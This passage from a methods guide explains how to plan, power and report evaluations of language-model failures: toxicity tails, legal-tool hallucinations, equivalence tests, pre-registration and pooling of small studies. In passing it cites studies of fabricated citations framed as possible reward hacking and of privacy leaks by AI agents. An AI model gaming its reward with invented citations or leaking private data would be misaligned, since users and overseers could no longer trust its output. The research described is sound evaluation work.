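Zhou asked whether two models with the same average toxicity, and the same average among their worst tenth of outputs, could still differ in the shape of the extreme tail. Four open-weight models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, each completed 30,000 prompts, and a classifier called Detoxify scored the completions for toxicity. Zhou measured the tail's shape with the tail index, which describes how quickly scores above a high threshold become rarer. A higher index means a heavier tail. At the main threshold, the top 5% of a model's scores count as extreme.

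A comparison has to pass five gates:

| Gate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| G1 | The 95% interval for the difference in average toxicity lies entirely within ±0.10. |
| G2 | The 95% interval for the difference in the average of the worst tenth lies entirely within ±0.20. |
| G3 | Each model has enough extreme cases, by default at least 500. |
| G4 | The extreme scores fit the distribution that the method assumes (p above 0.05 in an Anderson–Darling test). |
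| G5 | The tail index changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves two percentile points up or down. |

The tolerances in G1 and G2 are on a log-odds scale. These gates require positive evidence that the models are alike, because a non-significant difference could reflect a small sample. A pair that passes every gate supports the claim only if the 95% intervals for the two tail indices don't overlap and the indices differ by more than 0.10. If no pair qualifies, the researcher drops the hypothesis.

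The sample size comes from a standard power formula. For 80% power to detect a difference of 0.10 when the tail index (ξ) is near zero, each model needs

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + ξ)² / 0.10² ≈ 1,570 extreme cases

Because only 5% of outputs count as extreme, getting enough of them takes 31,400 prompts per model, slightly more than the 30,000 that Zhou ran. The protocol is also stricter than the test behind the formula, because it requires the estimate itself to exceed 0.10. In simulations with about this many extreme outputs, it therefore detected a true difference of 0.10 only about 46% of the time. Power reached 80% at a true difference of about 0.15.

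A pilot shows why the minimum number of extreme cases matters. Zhou ran one model on 2,000 prompts, with and without random noise added to its internal representation of the input. The tail index rose from 0.69 to 0.97, a difference of 0.28, which is nearly three times the smallest effect of interest. All the pilot data passed the goodness-of-fit test in G4, but the result failed G3 because there were only 100 extreme cases per condition. With 30,000 prompts, the indices were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of 0.009.

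Zhou presents the pilot as a false positive that a researcher using a naive analysis would have published. But the pilot's own results already gave reason for caution, because the intervals overlapped (0.24 to 1.00 and 0.65 to 1.33) and the difference was only about one standard error. For a tail index as high as the pilot's, such as 0.9, the formula also requires about 5,700 extreme cases per condition, not 1,570.

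The other gates caught different errors. Toxicity scores can't exceed 1, and many of the worst outputs scored just below that limit, which made the tails look heavy. G4 flagged the problem, and the heavy tails disappeared when Zhou converted the scores to log-odds. One pair of models then appeared to differ by 0.139, but only at one of the five thresholds that Zhou tried, so G5 rejected the difference.

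Zhou switched from the 95th percentile to the 99th for the final comparison after seeing the data. Zhou discloses this and warns that similar changes could produce a false positive in another study. The package-name study *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* kept a log of such deviations (see the next section). At the 99th percentile, 30,000 prompts leave only 300 extreme cases per model, fewer than G3 requires. Only one pair of models was similar enough to compare, and its tail indices differed by 0.095, with a margin of about 0.15. Zhou therefore interprets the result as no effect detected, not as proof that there is none.

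Zhou's protocol also avoids the main difficulty in a hallucination study, which is that the number of events isn't known in advance. It defines extreme cases as a fixed share of each model's scores, so 2,000 prompts always produce 100 of them at the 95th percentile. A researcher who copies the protocol to study hallucinations needs a stopping rule or a generous number of prompts to reach the minimum event count.

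### A legal study with plenty of failures

When failures are common, a few hundred prompts can be enough. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) report what they describe as the first pre-registered evaluation of AI legal research tools. They registered 202 queries on 22 March 2024, and legal experts scored every answer by hand.

LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of queries, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%. That is roughly 34 failures for each of the first two tools (exact 95% interval about 12% to 23%) and 67 for Westlaw (about 27% to 40%). These results refute the claim that the tools had eliminated hallucinations, and they show that Westlaw hallucinated more often than the other two. At a 1% failure rate, each tool would have produced about two failures, too few to rank them.

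Labelling errors would also have mattered much more. A fourth expert rescored 48 answers and disagreed with the original label on seven of them, an agreement rate of 85.4%. That is respectable when a third of answers contain a hallucination, but the same rate of disagreement would put about 30 of 202 labels in doubt, far more than the two expected failures.

Registering the queries prevented the researchers from choosing ones that made a tool look bad. However, the preprint, *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), lists small edits to 15 queries after registration, such as adding "U.S. District Court" to questions that might have seemed to be about state courts. It also discloses that the researchers had tried one query before registering.

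The list of tools also changed. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reported criticism of the early results for comparing LexisNexis's general research tool with a narrower Thomson Reuters product. The researchers initially lacked access to the Westlaw tool and ran the queries on it in late May, a month after finishing with the other tools. They deliberately chose challenging queries and say their rates don't estimate how often lawyers encounter hallucinations in practice.

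### Models that change faster than studies

Magesh and colleagues noticed the tools' answers changing during the study, particularly those from Lexis+ AI. Their paper appeared in April 2025, a year after most of the testing. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) warns that the technology changes faster than the research, so readers should look for patterns that persist across studies rather than rely on exact percentages.

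*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) points out that fast, exploratory work has driven much of the progress in language processing, and that pre-registration could do harm by restricting it. In *Preregistering NLP research* (2021), however, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer argue for registered reports, in which reviewers assess the plan before the study begins, as a basis for slower and firmer science.

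The objection applies most strongly to a rule that every study must be pre-registered. A researcher can explore freely, then register only the claim that needs a reliable test. Also, most of the delay in a hallucination study comes from checking answers rather than generating them.

Language models create another difficulty for pre-registration, because anyone can run a released model in minutes. A researcher could try dozens of prompts and settings, register the one that worked and then "confirm" it. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way to rule this out:

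1. Finalise the procedure on current models.
2. Register it, along with rules for which future models are eligible.
3. Wait for a release.
4. Run the analysis on the first eligible model.

The eligibility rules have to be precise enough for an outsider to tell whether a new release qualifies. The researcher should also specify how to handle invalid outputs and when to give up on a model and wait for the next one. In the period that Thomas and colleagues studied, a researcher who registered on a random day would have waited a median of 10.3 days for an eligible model.

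The researchers tested the proposal on models used to label data, not on hallucination rates. In one task, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, when presumably none were. In the other, models judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, where the second day should be chosen about half the time. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models and looked for false effects of at least three percentage points. Of the combinations that produced a false effect on one model, 17 of 23 in the first task and 32 of 44 in the second did not produce one on the next model. In the researchers' own pre-registered test, six of seven failed to carry over.

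Six of seven has an exact 95% interval from 42% to 99.6%, so the pre-registered test alone gives little information about how well the method works. In the food-diary result, 73% of effects vanished on a second try, which is also close to what chance would produce. With 100 pairs and no bias, a model would reach the 53% threshold about 31% of the time, so about 69% of false effects would vanish. Fresh data might therefore protect against such flukes as well as an unreleased model does, but with an unreleased model, readers don't have to trust that the researcher hadn't already run the test.

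Thomas and colleagues argue that waiting for a newer model without registering would not be enough, because the researcher could search for a favourable setting again. Four of the six models released after their registration still produced a false effect under at least one setting. A researcher could also register many plans privately and report only the one that worked, but Thomas and colleagues note that some registries block near-duplicates or make every plan public after a set period.

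The researcher should register the exact prompt, settings and batch size of the judge that counts hallucinations, because a judge's error rate can change with the number of items it is given at once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mislabelled none of 100 human-written reviews as AI-generated when given them one at a time, but 11 to 13 of them when given ten at once. If a hallucination judge's false-alarm rate rose by a similar amount and the true hallucination rate were 1%, false alarms would far outnumber real hallucinations.

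If the study is of a model that hasn't been released yet, the base rate is even less certain, because the pilot had to use an older model. If the new model hallucinates half as often, the chance of reaching 20 failures would fall from 90% to 4%. One solution is to generate and save all the answers the budget allows within a few days of the release, then check them in random order until the registered minimum is reached. That way, the model can't change partway through the study, and the researcher pays only for the checks needed.

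## How to report an underpowered result

A study that planned for 72 failures may run out of budget after finding only 12. The counts are still worth publishing, but readers need to know which claims the counts settle and which remain open. Figures below without a named source are calculations, often from invented examples.

### Supported, contradicted or inconclusive

A result can support a claim, contradict it, or be inconclusive, depending on where the confidence interval lies. Suppose the claim is that a model hallucinates in fewer than 1% of its answers. Five hallucinations in 2,590 answers support the claim, because the exact 95% interval (0.06% to 0.45%) is entirely below 1%. Forty in 2,000 contradict it, because the interval (1.4% to 2.7%) is entirely above 1%. Two in 200 are inconclusive, because the interval (0.1% to 3.6%) includes rates both below and above 1%.

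When a study compares two models, the verdict also depends on the smallest effect of interest. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes five ways an interval can lie relative to zero and that effect. The table adapts them to the ratio of the two models' failure rates, where 1 means no difference and a twofold difference is the smallest that matters.

| 95% interval for the ratio of A's rate to B's | "A fails more often than B" | "A fails at least twice as often as B" |
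|---|---|---|
| 2.3 to 6.0 | Supported | Supported |
| 1.2 to 3.4 | Supported | Inconclusive |
| 1.1 to 1.6 | Supported | Contradicted |
| 0.7 to 1.4 | Inconclusive | Contradicted |
| 0.4 to 5.6 | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |

The last two rows both give a non-significant p-value, but the interval from 0.7 to 1.4 rules out a twofold difference in either direction, while the interval from 0.4 to 5.6 rules out almost nothing of interest. "No difference" would be the wrong summary of the result with the wider interval.

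Zhang and Yao (2026) report an underpowered null result well in *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back*. They looked for links between individual listeners' brain activity and their ratings of music, with about 30 trials per person. The analysis had only a 10% to 13% chance of detecting even a correlation of 0.4, so they call it uninformative and do not treat it as evidence that no link exists.

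### Testing for equivalence

To show that two models fail about equally often, a researcher needs an equivalence test. The researcher has to reject the null hypothesis that the failure rates differ by at least a stated margin. Zhou's protocol used the same idea to check that two models had similar average toxicity.

The usual method is two one-sided tests, or TOST. Suppose a model hallucinates on 50 of 5,000 prompts and a compressed version of it on 55 of another 5,000. Before the study, the researcher chose a margin of 0.5 percentage points. The observed difference is 0.1 points, with a standard error of

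√(0.01 × 0.99/5,000 + 0.011 × 0.989/5,000) = 0.204 points

One test asks whether the compressed model could be worse by 0.5 points or more:

(0.1 − 0.5) / 0.204 = −1.96, p = 0.025

The other asks whether it could be better by 0.5 points or more:

(0.1 + 0.5) / 0.204 = 2.94, p = 0.002

Both p-values are below 5%, so the researcher can conclude that the two rates are within 0.5 points of each other. The researcher can also reach this conclusion by checking that the 90% interval, here −0.24 to +0.44 points, lies inside the margin. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* explains that the interval should be 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests has its own 5% risk of error.

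A small study can't pass an equivalence test even if the two models' results are identical. If each model fails on two of 200 prompts, an ordinary test for a difference gives a p-value of 1, but the 90% interval for the difference runs from −2.1 to +2.1 points by Newcombe's method, which suits low counts. If both true rates are 1%, a study needs about 6,800 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 0.5 points. It would produce about 136 failures in total, nearly twice as many as are needed to detect a twofold difference.

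Developers often claim equivalence without testing it. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. None stated a numerical margin in advance or included item-by-item outputs for the relevant tasks.

Singh also shows how much a small net difference can hide. Two compressed versions of one model scored within 0.58 points of each other on 1,000 mathematics problems. Yet 9.1% of answers were right in one version and wrong in the other, and 8.5% changed the opposite way. This disagreement rate, 17.66% in total, determines how many problems an equivalence test needs. For a margin of 2 points, Singh's formula gives

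(1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.1766 / 0.02² ≈ 2,730

Singh describes this as the number for 80% power, but if the true difference is zero, it gives only about 60% power, because the estimate can miss the margin on either side. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 accounts for both sides and raises the number to about 3,780.

A researcher who didn't choose a margin in advance can still report the smallest one the data would support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this for an AUROC close to chance, with more than 11,000 paired trials. With only 20 hallucinations, an observed AUROC of 0.5 would have a bound of about 0.11, so the detector's true AUROC could be 0.6. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures exclusion bounds because they rule out larger effects without showing that the remaining ones are too small to matter. Where its own bound is too wide, it advises reading the result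 as inconclusive.

### Why observed power adds nothing

Reviewers sometimes ask for the power of a study that found nothing significant. Researchers may be tempted to report observed power, which assumes that the true effect equals the observed one. *The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001) reports that 19 journals had published articles recommending power calculations after the experiment, and that two of those journals asked authors for them.

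They show that observed power is only the p-value in another form. For a one-sided test at the 5% level,

observed power = 1 − Φ(1.645 − z)

where z is the test statistic and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The p-value is 1 − Φ(z), so either number determines the other. A p-value of 0.05 always means an observed power of 50%, 0.20 means 21%, and 0.50 means 5%. A non-significant result therefore always comes with low observed power in this test, and reporting that power explains nothing about why the result was not significant.

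Observed power can even make the weaker evidence for no effect look stronger. Suppose two non-significant studies have one-sided p-values of 0.06 and 0.50, which give observed powers of 46% and 5%. Someone who trusts observed power would say that the first study makes a stronger case for no effect, because it had a better chance of finding one. But its much lower p-value means that it gives more evidence against the null hypothesis.

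Replication Index's *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey* (2016) argues that researchers apply Hoenig and Heisey's criticism of observed power too widely, but agrees that observed power is often uninformative for a single test. Even careful papers still report it. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of privacy leaks by AI agents, lists the minimum detectable effect for each part of the study and treats its smallest subgroups as descriptive, but also reports retrospective power for its main comparisons.

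Power is useful when the researcher calculates it for an effect chosen in advance. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, predicted that post-training, the stages after a model's initial training, would increase invented citations most on questions about obscure but real works. With the first 12 models, the study had 73% power to detect the registered effect, and the result was null. Naboulsi then added three more registered models under a rule fixed before collecting their answers, which raised the power to 83%, or somewhat less after correcting for multiple tests.

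The result was again null. The odds ratio for the predicted extra increase was 0.93 per stage of training (95% interval 0.86 to 1.01), where a ratio above 1 would favour the prediction. This null result is informative because the interval allows an extra increase of at most about 1% in the odds per stage.

### Reporting the minimum detectable effect

The useful power figure to publish is the design's minimum detectable effect, reported beside the interval. It shows what effects the study could detect, but the interval is still needed to show which effects the data ruled out. Hoenig and Heisey give an example with an estimate of 2 and a 95% interval from −0.01 to 4.01. The non-significant result does not exclude a true effect of 4, which is inside the interval, even though the test would have detected an effect of that size about 97% of the time.

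*A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026), a paper on deepfake detection, explains that a study can still detect effects smaller than its minimum detectable effect, but would do so less than 80% of the time.

When failures are rare, the planned minimum detectable effect depends on a guess at the base rate. If a comparison planned for 72 failures finds only 12, the minimum detectable effect rises from about a twofold difference to about a 6.7-fold difference. A researcher can recalculate it using only the total number of failures. This differs from calculating observed power, which also uses how the failures split between the models.

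### The package-name study

The November 2026 version of Aleksandr Churilov's *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* reports a null result with most of the details readers need. Churilov collected 199,840 generations from five models, using programming questions in Python and JavaScript, and counted references to software packages that don't exist. An attacker can publish a malicious package under such a name and wait for developers to install it.

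The models hallucinated 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions, and their rates per generation ranged from 2.2% to 3.4%. GPT-5.4-mini would rank worst if only the rate per mention were reported and best if only the rate per generation were, mainly because it refused so many prompts.

Earlier versions of the study checked names against old package lists. Churilov rechecked the names against the live registries, using two methods per registry and two rounds at least 12 hours apart. Each model's measured hallucination rate fell by about a fifth, and the published count of names that all five models invented fell from 127 to 104. The largest group of names wrongly counted as invented came from correct code, because some Python packages have one name in an import statement and another in the registry.

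The paper discloses that the old figure of 127 was wrong, since the stored data gave 139. The recheck therefore removed 35 names rather than 23. Of these, 26 came from correct import statements, five belonged to packages that already existed, one was an extraction error, and three had unclear status. A reader who sees only the abstract's "127" and "104" would underestimate the labelling error.

The null result concerns a list of the shared names that Churilov published by mistake, a day after privately warning a registry and a security firm about them in April 2026. The list stayed public for six months. Before checking which names people had registered in that time, Churilov filed a plan to compare the published names with unpublished ones that four of the five models had invented, matched by frequency and length.

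| Comparison | Published names registered | Unpublished names registered | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-registered | 0 of 87 | 2 of 101 | −2.0 (−6.9 to +2.5) |
| All names, descriptive | 1 of 104 | 24 of 2,178 | −0.1 (−1.1 to +4.2) |

Churilov states that the smallest rise the study could detect at 80% power was from 1% to about 10.5%. A log lists 20 deviations from the plan with dates and reasons. Thirteen entries predate the first live check, six came after it but before any group results, and one records a safety check after the analysis. The dates come from Churilov's own local repository, so readers have to take them on trust.

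This reporting is unusually good because it includes the counts, the interval, the detectable effect and the log, which let a reader judge the null result independently. The claim in the paper's summary that people register hallucinated names "not faster when published" is still too strong, because the interval includes a rise from 1% to 3%, which would triple the risk. The main comparison had only two registrations, so no result could have been significant. Even if both had been published names, the p-value would have been 0.21.

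A study that could detect only a rise of 9.5 points or more can still exclude one above 2.5, because the detectable effect describes the design before any data are collected, while the interval reflects the data. Here the data happened to favour the unpublished names. If someone had registered just one of the 87 published names, the interval's upper end would have been 4.4 points.

Someone registered one of the 104 published names, but the matched comparison excludes it because it is one of 17 names with no match in the comparison group. The wider comparison includes it, and its results are consistent with a rise of up to 4.2 points. The list also got little exposure, with 20 known downloads of the archived version and one known public copy. A list that attracted more attention could have a larger effect.

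### The null results in *Outcome Monitors*

*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) reports six null results with their detectable effects. Its system warns an AI agent when a tool returns suspicious data and lists other tools the agent could try. The study measured task completion rather than hallucination, but the reporting problem is the same. The table combines the detectable effects with the 95% intervals, which the paper gives elsewhere.

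| Comparison | Pairs | Difference in points (95% interval) | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning that names the fault, against a general warning | 114 | −2.6 (−11.4 to +6.1) | 18 points |
| Checking every result with another tool, against no checks | 114 | +2.6 (−2.6 to +7.9) | 19 points |
| Monitor on, against off, with no faults | 114 | 0.0 (−5.3 to +5.3) | 17 points |
| Warning at the fault, against a later warning | 114 | +0.9 (−4.4 to +6.1) | 18 points |
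| Warning without a tool list, against no warning | 114 | +0.9 (−6.1 to +7.9) | 18 points |
| Monitor on, against off, with wrong order totals | 50 | 0.0 (−16.0 to +16.0) | 23 points |

Panthi and Abdelfattah say plainly that these results do not establish equivalence, which is right because they set no equivalence margin in advance. But taken alone, the minimum detectable effects make five of the six comparisons look less precise than they were. A minimum detectable effect of 17 points usually corresponds to an interval that extends about 12 points on either side, but the interval for the monitor with no faults extends only 5.3 points.

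In that comparison, the monitor changed the outcome in only ten of 114 pairs, five for the better and five for the worse. With ten changes, the detectable effect is about 8 points, so the simulation behind the published figure of 17 points probably assumed that more outcomes would change. Someone who saw only the published figure might think the monitor could plausibly reduce completion by 10 points when nothing is wrong, but the interval excludes a reduction that large.

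The paper's claim that the gain comes from the tool list, "not additional diagnostic detail", is less secure. The tool list added 11.4 points, but the interval runs from 2.6 to 20.2, and naming the fault could still add as much as 6.1 points.

### What to include in the report

The next table reports a failed version of the earlier comparison between two legal assistants.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
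| Raw counts | Assistant A invented a case in 7 of 5,540 answers, and assistant B in 5 of 5,540. |
| Unit | One response, with one answer per prompt. An answer with several invented cases counts once. |
| Exact 95% intervals | 0.05% to 0.26% for A and 0.03% to 0.21% for B. The ratio is 1.4, with an interval from 0.4 to 5.6. |
| Planned and achieved episodes | 72 planned, 12 achieved. |
| Minimum detectable effect | Twofold with the planned 72 failures, about 6.7-fold with 12. |
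| Labelling error | Checkers rejected 3 of 15 suspected cases. They found no missed cases in 500 random answers that the lookup program had passed. |
| Deviations | After 2,000 answers, the researchers replaced the database of real cases and rechecked every earlier answer. |
| Verdict | Inconclusive. |

The labelling entry matters because the program could have missed more invented cases than the study found. Finding no missed cases in 500 answers rules out a miss rate above 0.6%, but that limit is more than five times the measured failure rate of 0.11%.

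A careful table won't help much if the abstract contains a misleading sentence, because many readers will read only the abstract. Here are three common examples.

| Misleading | Better |
|---|---|
| "The model did not hallucinate." | "Checkers found no hallucinations in 200 answers. If they missed none, the rate is below 1.5% with 95% confidence." |
| "The assistants were equally reliable (p = 0.77)." | "The assistants invented cases in 7 and 5 of 5,540 answers. The ratio could be anywhere from 0.4 to 5.6, so the comparison is inconclusive." |
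| "The detector catches 88% of hallucinations." | "The detector caught seven of eight hallucinations (95% interval 47% to 99.7%) and wrongly flagged 16 of 792 sound answers (1.2% to 3.3%)." |

### Whether to run small studies at all

One objection to underpowered studies is that they waste effort. A comparison with only about 12 failures will usually miss a twofold difference, so checkers may spend weeks comparing answers with sources and still get an inconclusive result.

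The other objection is that significant results from small studies exaggerate the effect, and early results often shrink with more data. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026), which tried to make models more empathetic by altering their internal activations, reports that one effect fell from 1.38 points in a sample of 8 to 0.62 in a sample of 50, where the interval included zero.

Both objections assume that each study must be judged on its own. Hernán argued for doing imprecise studies of existing data because several rough estimates are better than none. Counts of failures are particularly easy to combine. For example, six teams comparing the same two assistants could each give 800 new prompts to both, then combine their counts.

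| Study | Failures by A | Failures by B | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 10 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 9 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 8 | 4 | 0.39 |
| All six | 48 | 24 | 0.007 |

If only the third team publishes, readers will think that A fails five times as often as B. If all six teams publish, readers can pool the results, including those from the five studies that would have looked like wasted effort on their own. The pooled ratio of A's failure rate to B's is 2, with an interval from 1.2 to 3.4. That is strong evidence that A fails more often, though it doesn't settle whether A fails at least twice as often.

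A small study is worth running if the team commits to publishing its counts in a form others can use. It is hard to justify if the team will publish only a significant result, or if a release decision depends on that study alone.

### When pooling works

Adding up counts gives a valid answer only under certain conditions:

- The studies use the same unit, the same definition of a hallucination and the same versions of the models.
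- Their labelling errors are similar.
- Their prompts don't overlap, because failures on repeated prompts cluster.
- The choice of studies doesn't depend on their results. Adding studies until the total becomes significant raises the false-positive rate, just as adding prompts does.

Adding up failures across studies also requires each model to get the same share of the prompts in every study. Suppose two models both fail on 2% of legal questions and 0.2% of general ones. One team gives model A 2,000 legal questions and model B 500, and finds 40 and 10 failures. Another gives A 500 general questions and B 2,000, and finds one and four failures. The totals are 41 failures in 2,500 for A and 14 in 2,500 for B, so A appears to fail about three times as often, even though the models have the same failure rate in each study. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the models within each study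 and then combining the comparisons. The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test does this, and Churilov used it as a check on the package names.

Tests of a detector can be pooled in the same way if every team uses the same threshold. If a detector catches seven, six and seven of eight hallucinations in three studies, the pooled result is 20 out of 24, or 83%, with an interval from 63% to 95%. A single result of seven out of eight has an interval from 47% to 99.7%. If teams publish the label and detector score for every output, as Singh recommends for comparisons of compressed models, others can also remove duplicate prompts and apply a common threshold.
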